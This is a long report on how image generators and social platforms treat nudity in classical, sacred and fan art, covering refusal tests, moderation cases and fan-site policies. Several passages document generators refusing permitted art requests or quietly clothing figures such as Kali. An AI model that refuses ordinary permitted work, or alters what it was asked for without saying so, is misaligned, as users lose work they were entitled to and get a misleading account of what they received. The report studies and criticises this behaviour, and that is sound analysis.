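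Sexual prompts were blocked more than three times as often as those in any other category, a gap far too large to be chance. Hateful prompts usually produced a harmless picture. Part of the difference may be that hateful requests are easier to make harmless. A generator can leave the slur or caricature out of a hateful cartoon and still deliver a cartoon, but an explicit sex scene has no obvious harmless version. The test writers may also have made the sexual prompts blunter than the rest, or OpenAI's checks may stop sexual requests before the model can produce something milder.

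OpenAI has trained some of its models to redirect hostile requests. In the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, OpenAI says, the model reasons about requests first and turns hostile ones into safe ones. Graders found that 6.7 per cent of the pictures made in this mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0 per cent in the ordinary mode.

Generators refuse other harmful requests less readily. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators on 669 requests for pictures that would help someone do harm, such as fake official records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. Only one of the ten subject areas was sexual. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38 per cent. The prompts are too different from OpenAI's for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that the heavy blocking of sexual requests does not come from a general tendency to refuse. A check can recognise a naked body on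 sight, but not the harm in a forged record, which depends on what people do with it.

When a generator blocks a request for a permitted nude, the user at least notices, which may not happen if it adds clothing instead. A sari added to Kali removes part of the religious meaning, and a user who does not know the iconography might publish the picture as authentic. Refusal counts also miss altered pictures, so a fall in over-refusal from one model to the next could mean that more people are getting what they asked for, or only that more are getting altered pictures.

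### Religious figures

In a footnote to the "Other" row, OpenAI lists rare categories that "should be protected against", including religious figures, religious satire, compromising depictions of real people and attempts to get round the safeguards. OpenAI does not explain the rule for religious figures. It may want to prevent insulting pictures of them, or it may consider some pictures of them a problem in themselves. The first reading is more likely, because OpenAI wrote these test prompts to break its rules, and a ban on all religious figures would forbid ordinary images such as nativity scenes on Christmas cards.

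Even the narrow reading could affect sacred art. An insulting picture of a deity and a devotional one can look alike to someone outside the religion. Kali stands on her husband Shiva with her tongue out, and a model trained to detect mockery might misclassify that pose. An unclothed deity could also trigger the check on sexual content, so a request could be refused on either ground. *Yab-yum* would be the most likely to be refused, since it shows a religious figure in a sexual act. The same safeguard may also protect Hindus from sexualised pictures of Kali that many would find offensive, which is a reasonable aim for a provider.

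The figures cannot show which effect is larger, because OpenAI reports one result for the whole row, and the 23.9 per cent blocked could mostly be attempts to defeat the safeguards. All the prompts were also hostile, so they would not have included an ordinary request for an altar picture. Including satire is a separate problem, because mocking the clergy is an old and respectable use of art, and a rule that protects believers from ridicule also protects religious institutions from criticism.

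### What a test for myth and art would need

None of these tests includes requests for Botticelli's Venus, Kali or *yab-yum*. A useful test would have to begin with a written rule, and the one Song and colleagues wrote for a museum's digital archive shows how much the wording matters. It allows nudity in classical art and in cultural contexts, so Venus and Kali pass. It forbids sexually suggestive acts without any exception for art, so *yab-yum*, the lovers of Khajuraho and most pictures of Leda fail. It also bans swimwear outright, so a painting of a family in swimsuits on a beach would fail even though Cézanne's naked bathers would pass. Testers could label every request under two or three such rules and report the results separately to show how much of the apparent over-refusal depends on the labels.

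OVERT selected prompts because some model refuses them, which exaggerates the problem, and Yang's team selected the clearest cases, which hides it. Requests taken from sources unconnected to the filters, such as museum catalogues and temple guides, would give a fairer sample and include subjects that engineers are unlikely to think of. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a general test of image quality, sampled its Chinese and English prompts separately instead of translating one set, because Chinese and English speakers ask for different things in different ways. Its styles include the Buddhist murals of Dunhuang. A test of Hindu and Tibetan subjects would need prompts in Hindi, Bengali and Tibetan from people who use those images.

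Each request then needs variants that differ in one respect. Dai's team did this for stereotypes by keeping a scene fixed and changing a single attribute. For art, testers could ask for a clothed Venus, a nude Venus, a nude Venus as a photograph and a nude Venus for a lecture. If only the photograph fails, the generator is probably guarding against fake nudes, and if all the nudes fail, it is reacting to nudity. The clothed version also shows whether the name alone causes a failure. The set should include harmful variants too, such as Venus with a named actress's face, because otherwise a generator with no safeguards would get the best score.

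Tests of fan art also need a clothed comparison, because a generator can refuse a request over copyright. Some providers block well-known characters whatever they are wearing, and the InGuard tests include lookalikes to see whether a filter confuses them with the originals. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) records both how often a generator refuses and how often the protected character appears. That test doesn't cover nudity, but a test of undressed adult characters could use the same method and add the same characters fully clothed, to distinguish copyright blocks from refusals over nudity.

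Refusals are also hard to count. The same study had to treat an "unknown" error from Google's Nano Banana as a content refusal because that generator had no code for one. Repeating each request several times would help separate refusals from technical faults and catch requests that pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

Finally, reviewers would have to sort each result into refused, altered or faithful, and know the tradition well enough to notice a missing garland or an added sari. This would take time, because telling a 5 per cent failure rate from a 10 per cent one with reasonable confidence requires more than 400 requests on each side of the comparison. That is over twice as many as OpenAI seems to have used for its entire sexual category.

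## Recorded cases of blocked classical and religious images

Nobody seems to have run such a test, so the evidence about particular works comes mainly from individual cases. Most of the well-documented ones involve social media platforms, which moderated nude art for years before image generators became popular. Moderation is easier for a platform than for an image generator because the picture already exists and often has a famous title.

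### Courbet, the Venus of Willendorf and Vienna's museums

In 2011 Facebook closed the account of Frédéric Durand-Baïssas, a French schoolteacher who had posted Gustave Courbet's *The Origin of the World* (1866), a close view of a woman's genitals. He sued, but his right to sue under French law was not settled until 2016. Stapley-Brown (2018) reported that a Paris court found Facebook at fault in March 2018 but awarded no damages. The legal writer Higgins explains that Facebook had breached its contract by closing the account without notice, but Durand-Baïssas had been able to open another one and could not prove a significant loss. The dispute ended in 2019, and The Art Newspaper reported that Facebook would give an undisclosed sum to Le Mur, a street art group in Paris.

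The French court held that the evidence did not show "with the necessary rigour" that the painting had caused the closure, according to Artdaily's *French court throws out Facebook 'censorship' case* (2018). The timing makes the painting a likely cause, but eight years of litigation did not establish the reason. People still usually describe the case as the censorship of a masterpiece, and DW's *Artworks that have been banned by Facebook* includes it.

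Facebook changed its published rules while the case was under way. Harris (2015) reported in *Facebook now likes nudity—but only in art* that the company now allowed photographs of paintings and sculptures of nude figures, and that it would not say whether a French ruling that March had influenced the change.

Even under the new wording, Facebook removed a picture of the Venus of Willendorf, an 11-centimetre limestone figurine of a naked woman that is about 30,000 years old. Laura Ghianda, an Italian arts activist, posted the picture in December 2017, and Facebook took it down as pornographic, according to *Facebook censors 30,000 year-old Venus of Willendorf as 'pornographic'* (Dawson, 2018). The Natural History Museum in Vienna, which owns the figurine, protested publicly. DW's *Facebook apologizes for censoring prehistoric figurine* reported that the museum's director said no visitor had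 ever complained about the nakedness.

Facebook apologised, but its spokesperson cited the company's advertising policy. Hyperallergic's *Facebook Censored a Stone Age Nude Sculpture, Venus of Willendorf* (2018) noted that the spokesperson seemed to have mistaken Ghianda's post for an advertisement. Facebook admitted the error but did not convincingly explain it. A classifier may have flagged the picture, or a reviewer may have applied the wrong rule.

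In 2021, TikTok suspended and then blocked the account of the Albertina, an art museum in Vienna, over photographs by Nobuyoshi Araki, according to Waite (2021), in *Vienna museums launch a NSFW OnlyFans to display nude artworks*. ArtReview's *Vienna museums show censored art on OnlyFans* adds that the pictures showed a partly covered breast. It also reports that Facebook had rejected works by Egon Schiele from the city's Leopold Museum, and that sellers of poster space in Britain had found Schiele too explicit as well, so software was not the only obstacle.

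That October the Vienna Tourist Board opened an account on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. The Art Newspaper (2021) lists Schiele, Modigliani, Rubens and the Venus of Willendorf among the works and artists on offer. According to the Taipei Times (2021), the board's spokesperson, Helena Hartlauer, told reporters that the city found it "almost impossible" to use nudes in its publicity, and that some of the Modiglianis then on show at the Albertina were too explicit to use in advertisements for the exhibition. She also said that platforms had removed pictures and closed some accounts, according to GPB's *Vienna museums' social media posts got rejected for nudity*. Most of this coverage relies on the tourist board, which was running a publicity campaign. Her complaint about promotional material is still plausible, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has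 stricter rules for advertisements than for ordinary posts.

### What Meta allows now

Meta's current *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy is much more detailed than the 2015 sentence. It keeps the exception for "real world art", meaning photographs of paintings, sculptures and similar works, but limits most explicit examples to adults. It prohibits nudity in digital pictures, including AI-generated ones, whether or not they look realistic. The table applies these rules to works discussed above.

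| Picture in an ordinary post | What Meta's rule provides |
|---|---|
| Photograph of Botticelli's Venus, the Venus of Willendorf or *The Origin of the World* | Adults only, with a warning label, if the nudity is the focus |
| Photograph of a *yab-yum* painting | Adults only |
| Photograph of a painted *Leda and the Swan* | Adults only, as art showing sex with an animal, if the user posts it neutrally or to condemn it |
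| Generated Venus with a bare breast | Removal, even if she looks painted |

A fifteen-year-old can see Botticelli's Venus on a school trip to Florence but probably not on Instagram. Images of Leda and the swan are less certain to be allowed than the table suggests, because the same policy bans art that depicts bestiality as a fetish, and a reviewer has to decide whether a Renaissance painting of Leda falls under that ban.

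Meta's older wording left it unclear whether an AI-generated Venus could qualify as art, but under the current rule it cannot. Meta explains that it removes sexual images by default to keep out non-consensual and underage material. Because the rule sorts pictures by medium, reviewers do not have to judge whether a face belongs to a real person, but the rule also removes pictures that could not be mistaken for a photograph of anyone.

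Meta once allowed nudity in digital art but no longer does. Hyperallergic's *Leaked Document Lays Out Facebook's Policy on Sex and Nudity in Art* describes an internal slide show that the *Guardian* published in 2017. The policy in the slides allowed both nudity and sexual activity in "handmade art". Facebook had previously banned both in digital art, but the updated policy allowed digital nudity.

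The advertisers' version of Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy forbids nudity "even where otherwise permitted". Its introduction mentions exceptions for art and health, but the specific allowances that follow cover medical and breastfeeding pictures, not art. A museum can therefore post its Schiele nudes for adult followers, but on a plain reading it cannot pay to show them to anyone else.

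### Don't Delete Art

Artists' organisations began collecting cases of this kind systematically in 2020. According to Artists at Risk Connection's *Don't Delete Art*, the organisation and several partners, including the National Coalition Against Censorship, an American free speech group, launched an online gallery that May of works that platforms had banned or restricted. Its curators included the photographer Spencer Tunick, whose own work platforms had often censored. Riccio and colleagues later used cases from the Don't Delete Art campaign to test public classifiers.

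The campaign asks mainly for better procedure. PEN America's *On World Day Against Cyber Censorship, Coalition Launches New Anti-Censorship Resource* lists the campaign's demands as notice whenever a platform removes a post or shows it to fewer people, a right to appeal, and consistent enforcement. The Art Newspaper (2023) reported that in June 2023 supporters planned to collect signatures for a manifesto outside five New York art institutions and deliver it to Meta's offices. Artists also care about the reasons platforms give. The Art Newspaper (2022) reported that Meta had begun citing some artists for "Adult Sexual Solicitation" instead of nudity, in effect accusing them of offering sex.

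The National Coalition Against Censorship submitted its *Oversight Board Public Comments* (2026) with Don't Delete Art to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Of the closed-account cases that artists had brought to the coalition, it concluded that Meta had acted in error in half. The artists' own appeals had failed before the coalition intervened. The coalition acknowledges that it knows only about the cases people report. Artists who plainly broke the rules have less reason to ask for help, so the error rate for all closed accounts is probably lower than half. But the sample also misses artists who gave up or had never heard of the coalition. Meta could settle the matter by publishing how many accounts it closes, how many owners appeal and how many accounts it restores, as the comments request.

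Reduced visibility is even harder to document than removal, because many artists get no notice of a violation and a fall in views can have other causes. Leah Schrager, who makes dreamlike, vaguely bodily pictures with generative AI, found that few people were seeing them, according to Hyperallergic's *Meta's Anti-Nudity Algorithms Go After AI Artists*. She could tell that this was not just a lack of interest because Instagram had notified her of a violation for supposedly suggestive content.

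In *Censorship of Figurative Art and AI-Algorithms*, the painter Michael Newberry (2026) describes showing one of his nudes to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three identified it as a painting and said it was not pornographic. He infers that platforms know they are hiding art. One picture and a leading question cannot support that, and Meta restricts many painted nudes to adults even after recognising them as art. But the test does suggest that platforms now have less of a technical excuse for confusing an oil painting with pornography.

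### Generators that refused old subjects

Refusals by image generators are less well documented, because usually only the person who typed the prompt sees them. The most careful account is *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words* (Zweig, 2025), by an art historian who gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 short descriptions of biblical paintings written around the year 400 by the Christian poet Prudentius. DALL-E 2 refused one of them, citing the content policy. The refused text describes the Adoration of the Magi, with the child "on the virgin's breast" and a reference to Mary's pure womb.

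Zweig then changed the text one word at a time. Writing "the virgin Mary" did not help, and neither did replacing "breast" with "lap". The request went through only after he also removed "womb", a word in the Hail Mary prayer. Particular words therefore very likely caused the refusal, although Zweig could not see the filter itself. He found that wording also mattered for violent scenes. DALL-E 2 drew "the crucifixion" but refused a plain description of a man nailed to a cross with a wound in his side. NightCafe, another service, refused "Massacre of the Innocents", the title of a common subject in Christian art.

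Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, tried 161 prompts, 30 of them about artistic nudity, on five generators: Midjourney, DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and three from Stability AI. Every generator blocked every prompt that contained "nude" or a related word, including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Requests for new versions of Botticelli's Venus, Michelangelo's *David* and Leonardo's *Leda and the Swan* each met some restriction from at least one generator. All but Midjourney blocked the prompt for a breastfeeding baby.

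In this audit, a restriction could mean only that a generator returned two pictures instead of four, and the researchers usually tried each prompt once. Some generators produced nude Venuses when the prompt left out the word "nude", so they seem to have reacted to the wording more than the subject. That would also explain why all five accepted "ancient Indian sculptures from Khajuraho", which doesn't contain the word. Their acceptance of that prompt is weak evidence of how they would treat a direct request for one of the site's erotic panels.

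The designer Charis Tsevis reports that Midjourney refused to describe in words the line drawing of a naked man and woman that NASA sent into space on the Pioneer 10 probe in 1972. He also remembers that Midjourney used to produce a woman in a tracksuit when asked for a female Olympian in mid-throw, a fault he says it later fixed.

Forum complaints add varied but imprecise cases. *Nudity and other issues which appear to violate Adobe Generative AI Guidelines* (2022), a thread on Adobe's site with 186 replies, opens with a complaint from Steven Williams, a photographer of classic nudes, that he could not use the company's AI tools to edit even the backgrounds of his pictures. When another user reported that Adobe had rejected "girl on a beach reading a book", a staff member found that the prompt worked with "woman" instead, with or without a bikini. Extra caution with "girl" in a beach scene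 is appropriate, since the word can mean a child. In *Breastfeeding mother should actually be breastfeeding* (2023), a user complained that Adobe's generator would not show breastfeeding.

Someone in the longer thread claimed that Adobe blocked Christian imagery. Another user replied that a prompt about people from Nazareth kneeling in prayer had worked. Neither could see why a given prompt was refused, and a subject that looks like the cause may not be. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* found that Microsoft's generator rejected "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius", so a similar block on "Venus" could be mistaken for a nudity rule.

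Image generators accept many sacred subjects. In *From Verse to Vision*, Chrostowski and Najda (2025) used DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT to make teaching images of the baptism of Jesus and the Last Supper, and it produced all four pictures they analyse. They complain that the results are theologically shallow, and they cite research that found DALL-E leaving out crosses and halos. Religious educators may get bland pictures more often than refusals.

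These accounts cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate, because people write about absurd refusals, not about successful requests or borderline ones that a filter rightly blocked. They also write in the languages and about the traditions they know. Most of the religious cases above are Christian, and accounts of a generator refusing a Hindu or Jain image are much harder to find. Such refusals may be rare, or the people who encounter them may complain elsewhere or not at all. Most of the generators involved date from 2022 to 2025, and providers have since replaced many of them.

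### What nakedness means in sacred images

Filters designed around pornography treat clothing as the safe option. In several religious traditions, clothing changes the subject of the picture.

Kali's devotees commonly explain that she is "sky-clad", dressed only in space, because nothing limits or conceals her. Some tantric interpretations add that she has thrown off illusion. In many popular prints, her hair and ornaments cover most of her body. Worshippers still notice that she is naked. In a song attributed to Ramprasad Sen, an 18th-century Bengali poet, the singer affectionately asks her whether she isn't ashamed to go about like that. The question makes sense only because a mother and a goddess would normally be dressed.

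Lajja Gauri is far more explicit. Indian sculptors, many of them in the Deccan, carved this goddess during the first millennium, often with a lotus in place of her head and her legs spread to show her vulva. Scholars connect the posture with birth, fertility and the abundance of the land, and women have prayed to her for children. The image has no modest version, because the exposed vulva is its subject. Adobe's ban on "explicit nudity" would almost certainly exclude her, but Stability AI's list of sexual acts might not, since she is not having sex.

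The two main branches of Jainism, an ancient Indian religion that teaches non-violence and detachment from possessions, disagree about nakedness. Monks of the Digambara ("sky-clad") branch wear nothing, because they consider even a loincloth a possession. Their images of the Jinas, the religion's great teachers, are also naked, with a still pose and lowered eyes. The best-known Digambara statue, at Shravanabelagola in southern India, is a nude figure of the saint Bahubali about 17 metres tall. Monks and nuns of the Shvetambara ("white-clad") branch wear white robes, and their images often have a carved loincloth, jewels or inlaid eyes. Adding a loincloth to an AI-generated image of a Digambara Jina to make it acceptable would mean taking sides in a dispute nearly two thousand years old.

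In Genesis, Adam and Eve are naked and feel no shame until they eat the forbidden fruit, and then they cover themselves with fig leaves. Their nakedness stands for innocence before they eat and guilt afterward, so a picture of Eden with a dressed Adam contradicts the story. Masaccio painted the couple leaving the garden naked in a Florentine fresco of the 1420s. Somebody added leaves in the 17th century, and restorers removed them in the 1980s. In images of the nursing Madonna, Mary's bare breast shows that Christ was a real infant who needed milk, which was a serious point of doctrine.

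### Believers who disagree

The case of the Indian painter M. F. Husain shows how much members of one religion can disagree. Husain, who came from a Muslim family, drew and painted nude Hindu goddesses. Protests began in the 1990s after a magazine reprinted some of the pictures. More followed in 2006 over a painting of a naked woman whose hair forms the Himalayas. An online charity auction for earthquake victims had advertised the painting as *Bharat Mata*, or Mother India, whom many Hindus revere as a goddess.

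Husain apologised and promised to withdraw the painting, according to South Asia Times' *No criminal case against M. F. Husain* (2008). write2kill.in's *Husain's paintings not obscene* names several Hindu nationalist groups that threatened him. People filed criminal complaints in several states for obscenity and offending religious feeling, and he went into exile. He died abroad in 2011, according to ThePrint.

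In *Maqbool Fida Husain vs Raj Kumar Pandey* (2008), Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul of the Delhi High Court dismissed the complaints over *Bharat Mata*. He began with the history of Indian art, listing temples with carvings of couples, from Khajuraho to Konarak, and wrote that the essence of ancient erotic art in India was religious. He also recorded Husain's statement that he had sold the painting two years before the auction and never given it a title. Without the title, the picture is a nude with a landscape for hair. With an image generator, the prompt serves as the title, so a request for "Mother India, nude" would be much more provocative than a description of the same picture.

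The Hindu reports that Kaul's ruling disposed of four of the seven known cases, and that he condemned a "new puritanism" practised in the name of cultural purity. That September the Supreme Court refused to revive the prosecution. Legalpoint India's *SC trashes obscenity charge on Husain* (2008) reports that the Chief Justice asked why nobody objected to similar figures on temples, and advised people who disliked the paintings not to look at them.

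Critics often answered the comparison with temples by saying that the carvings belong to a devotional tradition and that Husain had painted Muslim women fully dressed. Modern household prints show some of his subjects, such as Saraswati, the goddess of learning, in a sari, though ancient sculptors often carved goddesses bare-breasted. These critics objected to who had painted the goddess nude and why. The courts decided only that the paintings were not crimes, and believers could still find them insulting.

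Catholics had the same argument about Michelangelo's *Last Judgment*, which he finished in the Sistine Chapel in 1541. It shows hundreds of figures, many of them naked because the dead rise without clothes. Biagio da Cesena, the pope's master of ceremonies, reportedly said that it belonged in a bathhouse. Pietro Aretino, who had written obscene sonnets for Giulio Romano's banned prints, also attacked it as indecent. In 1564, soon after the Council of Trent had condemned lascivious religious images, church authorities ordered the offending parts covered. The painter Daniele da Volterra added draperies, and Romans nicknamed him "the breeches-maker".

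Restorers removed some of the later draperies in the 1990s but kept Daniele's as part of the painting's history. After the restoration, Pope John Paul II called the chapel a sanctuary of the theology of the human body, although an earlier pope's officials had covered the naked saints out of reverence.

A provider cannot settle when sacred figures may be shown nude by deferring to "the Hindu view" or "the Catholic view". Allowing nude deities would let a Digambara Jain teacher illustrate a lesson properly, but it would also let anybody generate a nude Saraswati, which many Hindus would consider an insult. A ban would prevent that insult but class the Digambaras' most sacred images as indecent. OpenAI already lists religious figures among the subjects it tries to protect, but protecting Saraswati from nude depictions and allowing correct, nude images of Bahubali need different rules.

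A provider could compromise by allowing nudity only where a tradition depicts the figure naked. That would admit Kali, Lajja Gauri, the Digambara Jinas, and Adam and Eve, and exclude the goddesses in Husain's most disputed pictures. This would work for well-known figures, but the provider would have to decide what is orthodox, and the rule would forbid work that India's highest court considered art. It would also hold each tradition to one position on nudity, although such positions can change, as happened with the *Last Judgment*.

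The Chief Justice's advice not to look suits an image generator better than a museum or a social network, because only the user who requested a generated image of Saraswati sees it until they share it. This is a reason for generators to be more permissive than platforms about sacred nudity and to leave most questions of public offence to the places where people post the pictures. The argument weakens if the generator is part of a social network, where making and publishing a picture may take a single click.

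## Rules and experience in fan communities

Fan works are stories, drawings, comics and videos that admirers make about existing characters, usually without asking the owners. *Star Trek* fans were printing their own magazines in the late 1960s, and Tokyo's Comic Market, where amateurs sell comics to each other, began in 1975. Many fan works are sexual. Official versions often stop at a kiss or leave romance out, so people who wanted Captain Kirk and Mr Spock to be lovers had to write those scenes themselves. Other fans make sexual works because they find a character attractive. Sites that host sexual fan works had rules about them long before image generators appeared.

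### Ratings in place of removal

Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a non-profit site run by volunteers. It has more than 10 million users and over 16.7 million works, according to FIRE, an American free speech group. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* says fans founded it partly because commercial sites had welcomed fan works while the sites were growing, then banned some of them.

Under AO3's *Content Policy*, in force since November 2024, volunteers do not remove works for being offensive. Authors must either rate each work and warn readers about things like graphic violence or rape, or add a tag saying they have chosen not to. Readers who see that tag should assume the work could contain anything. Only the small pictures that users choose as icons must suit a general audience, presumably because nobody can avoid seeing them.

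When somebody complains about an explicit story on AO3, moderators check by hand that its labels meet the site's minimum standard. They never have to decide whether the story is art. AO3 says that more than 15 per cent of each year's complaints concern works that offend someone but break no rule, such as explicit fiction about real people. Some fans want stricter rules. In May 2023 a group campaigned for a policy on racist abuse, which ratings do little to prevent.

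AO3 can take this approach partly because it hosts mostly text, carries no advertising and relies on donations. Commercial platforms also have to satisfy advertisers, card companies and app stores.

### Tumblr's ban and its exception for art

Tumblr, a blogging site popular with fan artists, allowed pornography until 2018. That November its app disappeared from Apple's App Store after people found child sexual abuse images on some blogs. On 3 December the company announced a ban on adult content, effective two weeks later. The ban covered photographs and videos of genitals or "female-presenting nipples", and any picture of a sex act, including drawings, according to The Independent's *Tumblr porn ban*. The exceptions included breastfeeding, written erotica and nudity in art such as sculptures and illustrations (Fortune, 2018).

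Tumblr's written rules still allowed Botticelli's Venus and a drawing of an undressed adult character. The exception covered nudity but not sex, so it would not have protected a *yab-yum* painting or a drawing of two characters having sex. An article in The Conversation complained that Tumblr was preserving "a class-based distinction between art and pornography", much as the authorities in Renaissance Italy tolerated a duke's erotic fresco but destroyed cheap prints.

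Tumblr used software to find banned pictures, and the digital rights group EFF argued in *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* that the software did not work. An exception for art does little if the filter cannot recognise art, and the public classifiers that Riccio's team tested six years later still had trouble recognising it.

The most quoted evidence about Tumblr's ban is a fall in traffic. IFLScience reported that the analytics firm SimilarWeb had counted 521 million visits in December 2018, 437 million in January and 369.5 million in February, a drop of 29 per cent in two months. The Independent claimed, based on the January figure, that a fifth of Tumblr's users had deserted it, but SimilarWeb counted visits, not people, and the January fall was only 16 per cent. Because February is a short month, visits per day fell less than the monthly total, by about 21 per cent between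 December and February.

Tumblr's ban on adult content very likely cost it a good deal of traffic. Some users were staying away as part of a "log off" protest, according to The Independent's *Tumblr defends controversial porn ban despite 20 per cent drop in traffic*, and December may have been unusually busy because people were arguing about the ban or saving their blogs. IFLScience cites a study that classed up to 22 per cent of Tumblr's users as consumers of adult content. That is close to the 20 per cent fall in traffic, but the totals don't show whether those users left, or how many artists went with them. Sybert (2021), in *The demise of #NSFW*, studied 238 Tumblr posts about the ban and found that users disputed the owners' right to govern the site at all.

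In November 2022 Tumblr, by then under a new owner, allowed nudity again behind a label for mature content but kept its ban on explicit images of sex.

### How pixiv and DeviantArt treat AI-made work

On pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrations and comics, artists may post sexual drawings if they mark them as adult. When AI-made pictures began to arrive in large numbers, the site continued to allow them, but in October 2022 it announced a label for AI-made work, a search filter to hide it and separate popularity rankings (pixiv, 2022). It was stricter about paid work. From May 2023, it stopped artists from accepting paid requests for AI-made work (pixiv, 2023). Siliconera's *Pixiv FANBOX Bans AI Art 'for the Time Being'* reports that pixiv's subscription service, FANBOX, also barred AI images.

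In April 2024 pixiv banned all photographs and photorealistic pictures from its illustration pages. The old rule had covered only those that people could interpret as sexual. The company explained that some realistic images seem innocent until a viewer knows the context, and its examples included realistic depictions of minors in swimsuits (pixiv, 2024).

Meta's rule for Instagram is almost the opposite of pixiv's. Pixiv would accept a generated Venus that looks like a tempera painting if it had the right labels, but on a literal reading its rule would not allow a photograph of the original. Pixiv's rule is better aimed at fake nudes because it bans pictures that could pass for a real person but does not ban drawings.

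DeviantArt, an older art site, asks members to tag nudity and sexual themes as mature. In late 2022 it launched its own image generator, DreamUp, which runs on Stable Diffusion. According to DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*, the site tags DreamUp's pictures as AI-made, lets viewers limit how many they see, and bans using the generator for explicit images or deepfakes. DeviantArt is one of the few companies that both host and generate pictures, and its rule is stricter for the ones it generates.

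### Fans who want no AI images

Good surveys of fan artists' views on AI images are hard to find, but the artists' actions give some idea. The art sites Newgrounds and Fur Affinity had banned AI-made work before DeviantArt released its image generator, DreamUp, according to AI Business' *DeviantArt Unveils AI Image Generation, Then Backtracks*. DeviantArt, which then had more than 65 million registered users, angered many of them by requiring artists to opt out if they did not want the generator to use their work. One artist told Dazed, in *'I feel betrayed'*, that they had deleted everything they had posted.

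According to Tubefilter, DeviantArt's chief executive, Moti Levy, wrote in January 2026 that there had been no mass exodus and that the community was "larger than ever". His statement is consistent with artists having left, because a site can gain members while losing established illustrators.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators on pixiv who faced more and less competition from AI. Those who drew characters especially common in AI images, from franchises such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others did. They also avoided tags popular with AI posters and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. Because the study didn't measure opinions, it can't separate artists who objected to AI from those who had lost their audience to it.

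People who defend adult fan art against filters may not want looser nudity rules for image generators. An illustrator can insist on the right to draw a game character naked and still resent a program trained on such drawings that makes another in ten seconds.

### Characters who look under age

Many popular anime and game characters are still at school, and others are adults whom artists draw with childlike faces. Nearly all providers forbid sexual images of minors, including fictional ones, regardless of any label or stated purpose. Laws on such images vary more than the providers' rules do.

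In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that Congress could not ban all computer-generated sexual images that appeared to show minors, since they can be made without involving a real child. Congress passed a narrower law in 2003 that covers obscene drawings, cartoons and sculptures of minors in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the child exists. A separate provision treats sexually explicit computer images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor as child pornography, without requiring proof of obscenity.

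The United Kingdom is stricter about drawings. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it a crime to possess a pornographic drawing of a child that is obscene or grossly offensive and shows certain sexual acts or focuses on the genitals. A figure counts as a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some physical features are adult, so an artist has little defence in saying that a character is thirty in the story if the drawing looks like a twelve-year-old. Older legislation covers realistic generated images.

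Japan's child pornography law dates from 1999 and has also covered possession for sexual purposes since 2014. It protects real children, and legislators left out fictional characters after manga artists and publishers objected. A general ban on obscene material still applies, so Japanese publishers obscure genitals in adult comics.

A drawing that is legal in Tokyo can be a crime to own in London. From 25 April 2024, pixiv barred accounts set to the US or UK from posting sexualised depictions of minors, among other things, 404 Media reported. It also barred them from posting anything obscene under wording taken from the Miller test, so artists had to guess what a jury would decide. At first, users could easily avoid the rule by changing the region on their accounts, according to Automaton West's *Pixiv to impose restrictions on US and UK users, targeting "obscene" content*.

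AO3's limit is much narrower than most providers'. It bars sexual images of real children that are photographs or look like photographs, but it permits written fiction about child abuse. Providers have little reason to copy this rule. They can require that a character is an adult in the story and looks like one, and refuse doubtful cases. This will wrongly block some adult characters in styles that make everyone look young, but most people would accept that.

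### An actor's face

People who draw Indiana Jones can make him recognisable with the hat and whip, but his familiar face is Harrison Ford's. Ford agreed to play the part, but not to appear in strangers' erotic pictures. Painters of Venus also used living models, but hardly anyone today could recognise them.

The strictest rule came from Civitai, a site where people share image models and adapters, which are small add-on files that let a model reproduce one character, style or face. In May 2025 it banned every depiction of a real person, however innocent. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) gave fan art of Indiana Jones as an example of what was no longer allowed. The number of adapters on the site that copied real people helps explain such a broad rule. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that they made up 33,804 of 221,304 items on Civitai, or 15 per cent.

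404 Media reported that users saved copies of the banned models and re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. Others presumably remain on people's own computers. Still, a model that takes effort to find will reach fewer casual users than one on a popular site.

A ban that includes fully clothed adventurers is much broader than preventing fake nudes requires. A narrower rule would forbid nude or sexual pictures with an actor's recognisable face but allow the character in another design. That works for superheroes, whom comic artists drew for decades before any actor played them, but less well for characters who began on film. Reviewers will also disagree about whether the face in a stylised drawing is the actor's.

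Archive of Our Own (AO3) allows explicit stories about real people, as long as nobody posts them in a way designed to reach their subjects. Realistic pictures carry more risk than stories, and laws on fake nudes increasingly apply to them, so AO3's policy is a poor guide for image generators.

### Characters that companies own

Almost every character in modern fan art belongs to someone, unlike Leda or Botticelli's Venus. AO3 considers transformative fan works legal and rejects complaints about their mere existence. Its parent organisation is ready to defend them in court but does not promise to fight every case, according to AO3's *Terms of Service*. AO3 also hosts explicit works about characters whose creators have said they dislike such works.

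A provider that charges for pictures has a weaker fair use defense, because American courts consider whether copying is commercial. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, including clothed ones. Some companies avoid the question by barring the names. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* prohibits generative image prompts that mention a fictional character, film or comic, or that ask for something "in the style of" another work.

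Even if a provider allowed erotic drawings of fictional adults, fans might still get refusals for the characters they care about. The change would mainly benefit people who draw their own characters.

### Payment companies as rule makers

Civitai had about 3 million registered users by November 2024 and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). In spring 2025 the site banned images of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the change to pressure from card payment processors.

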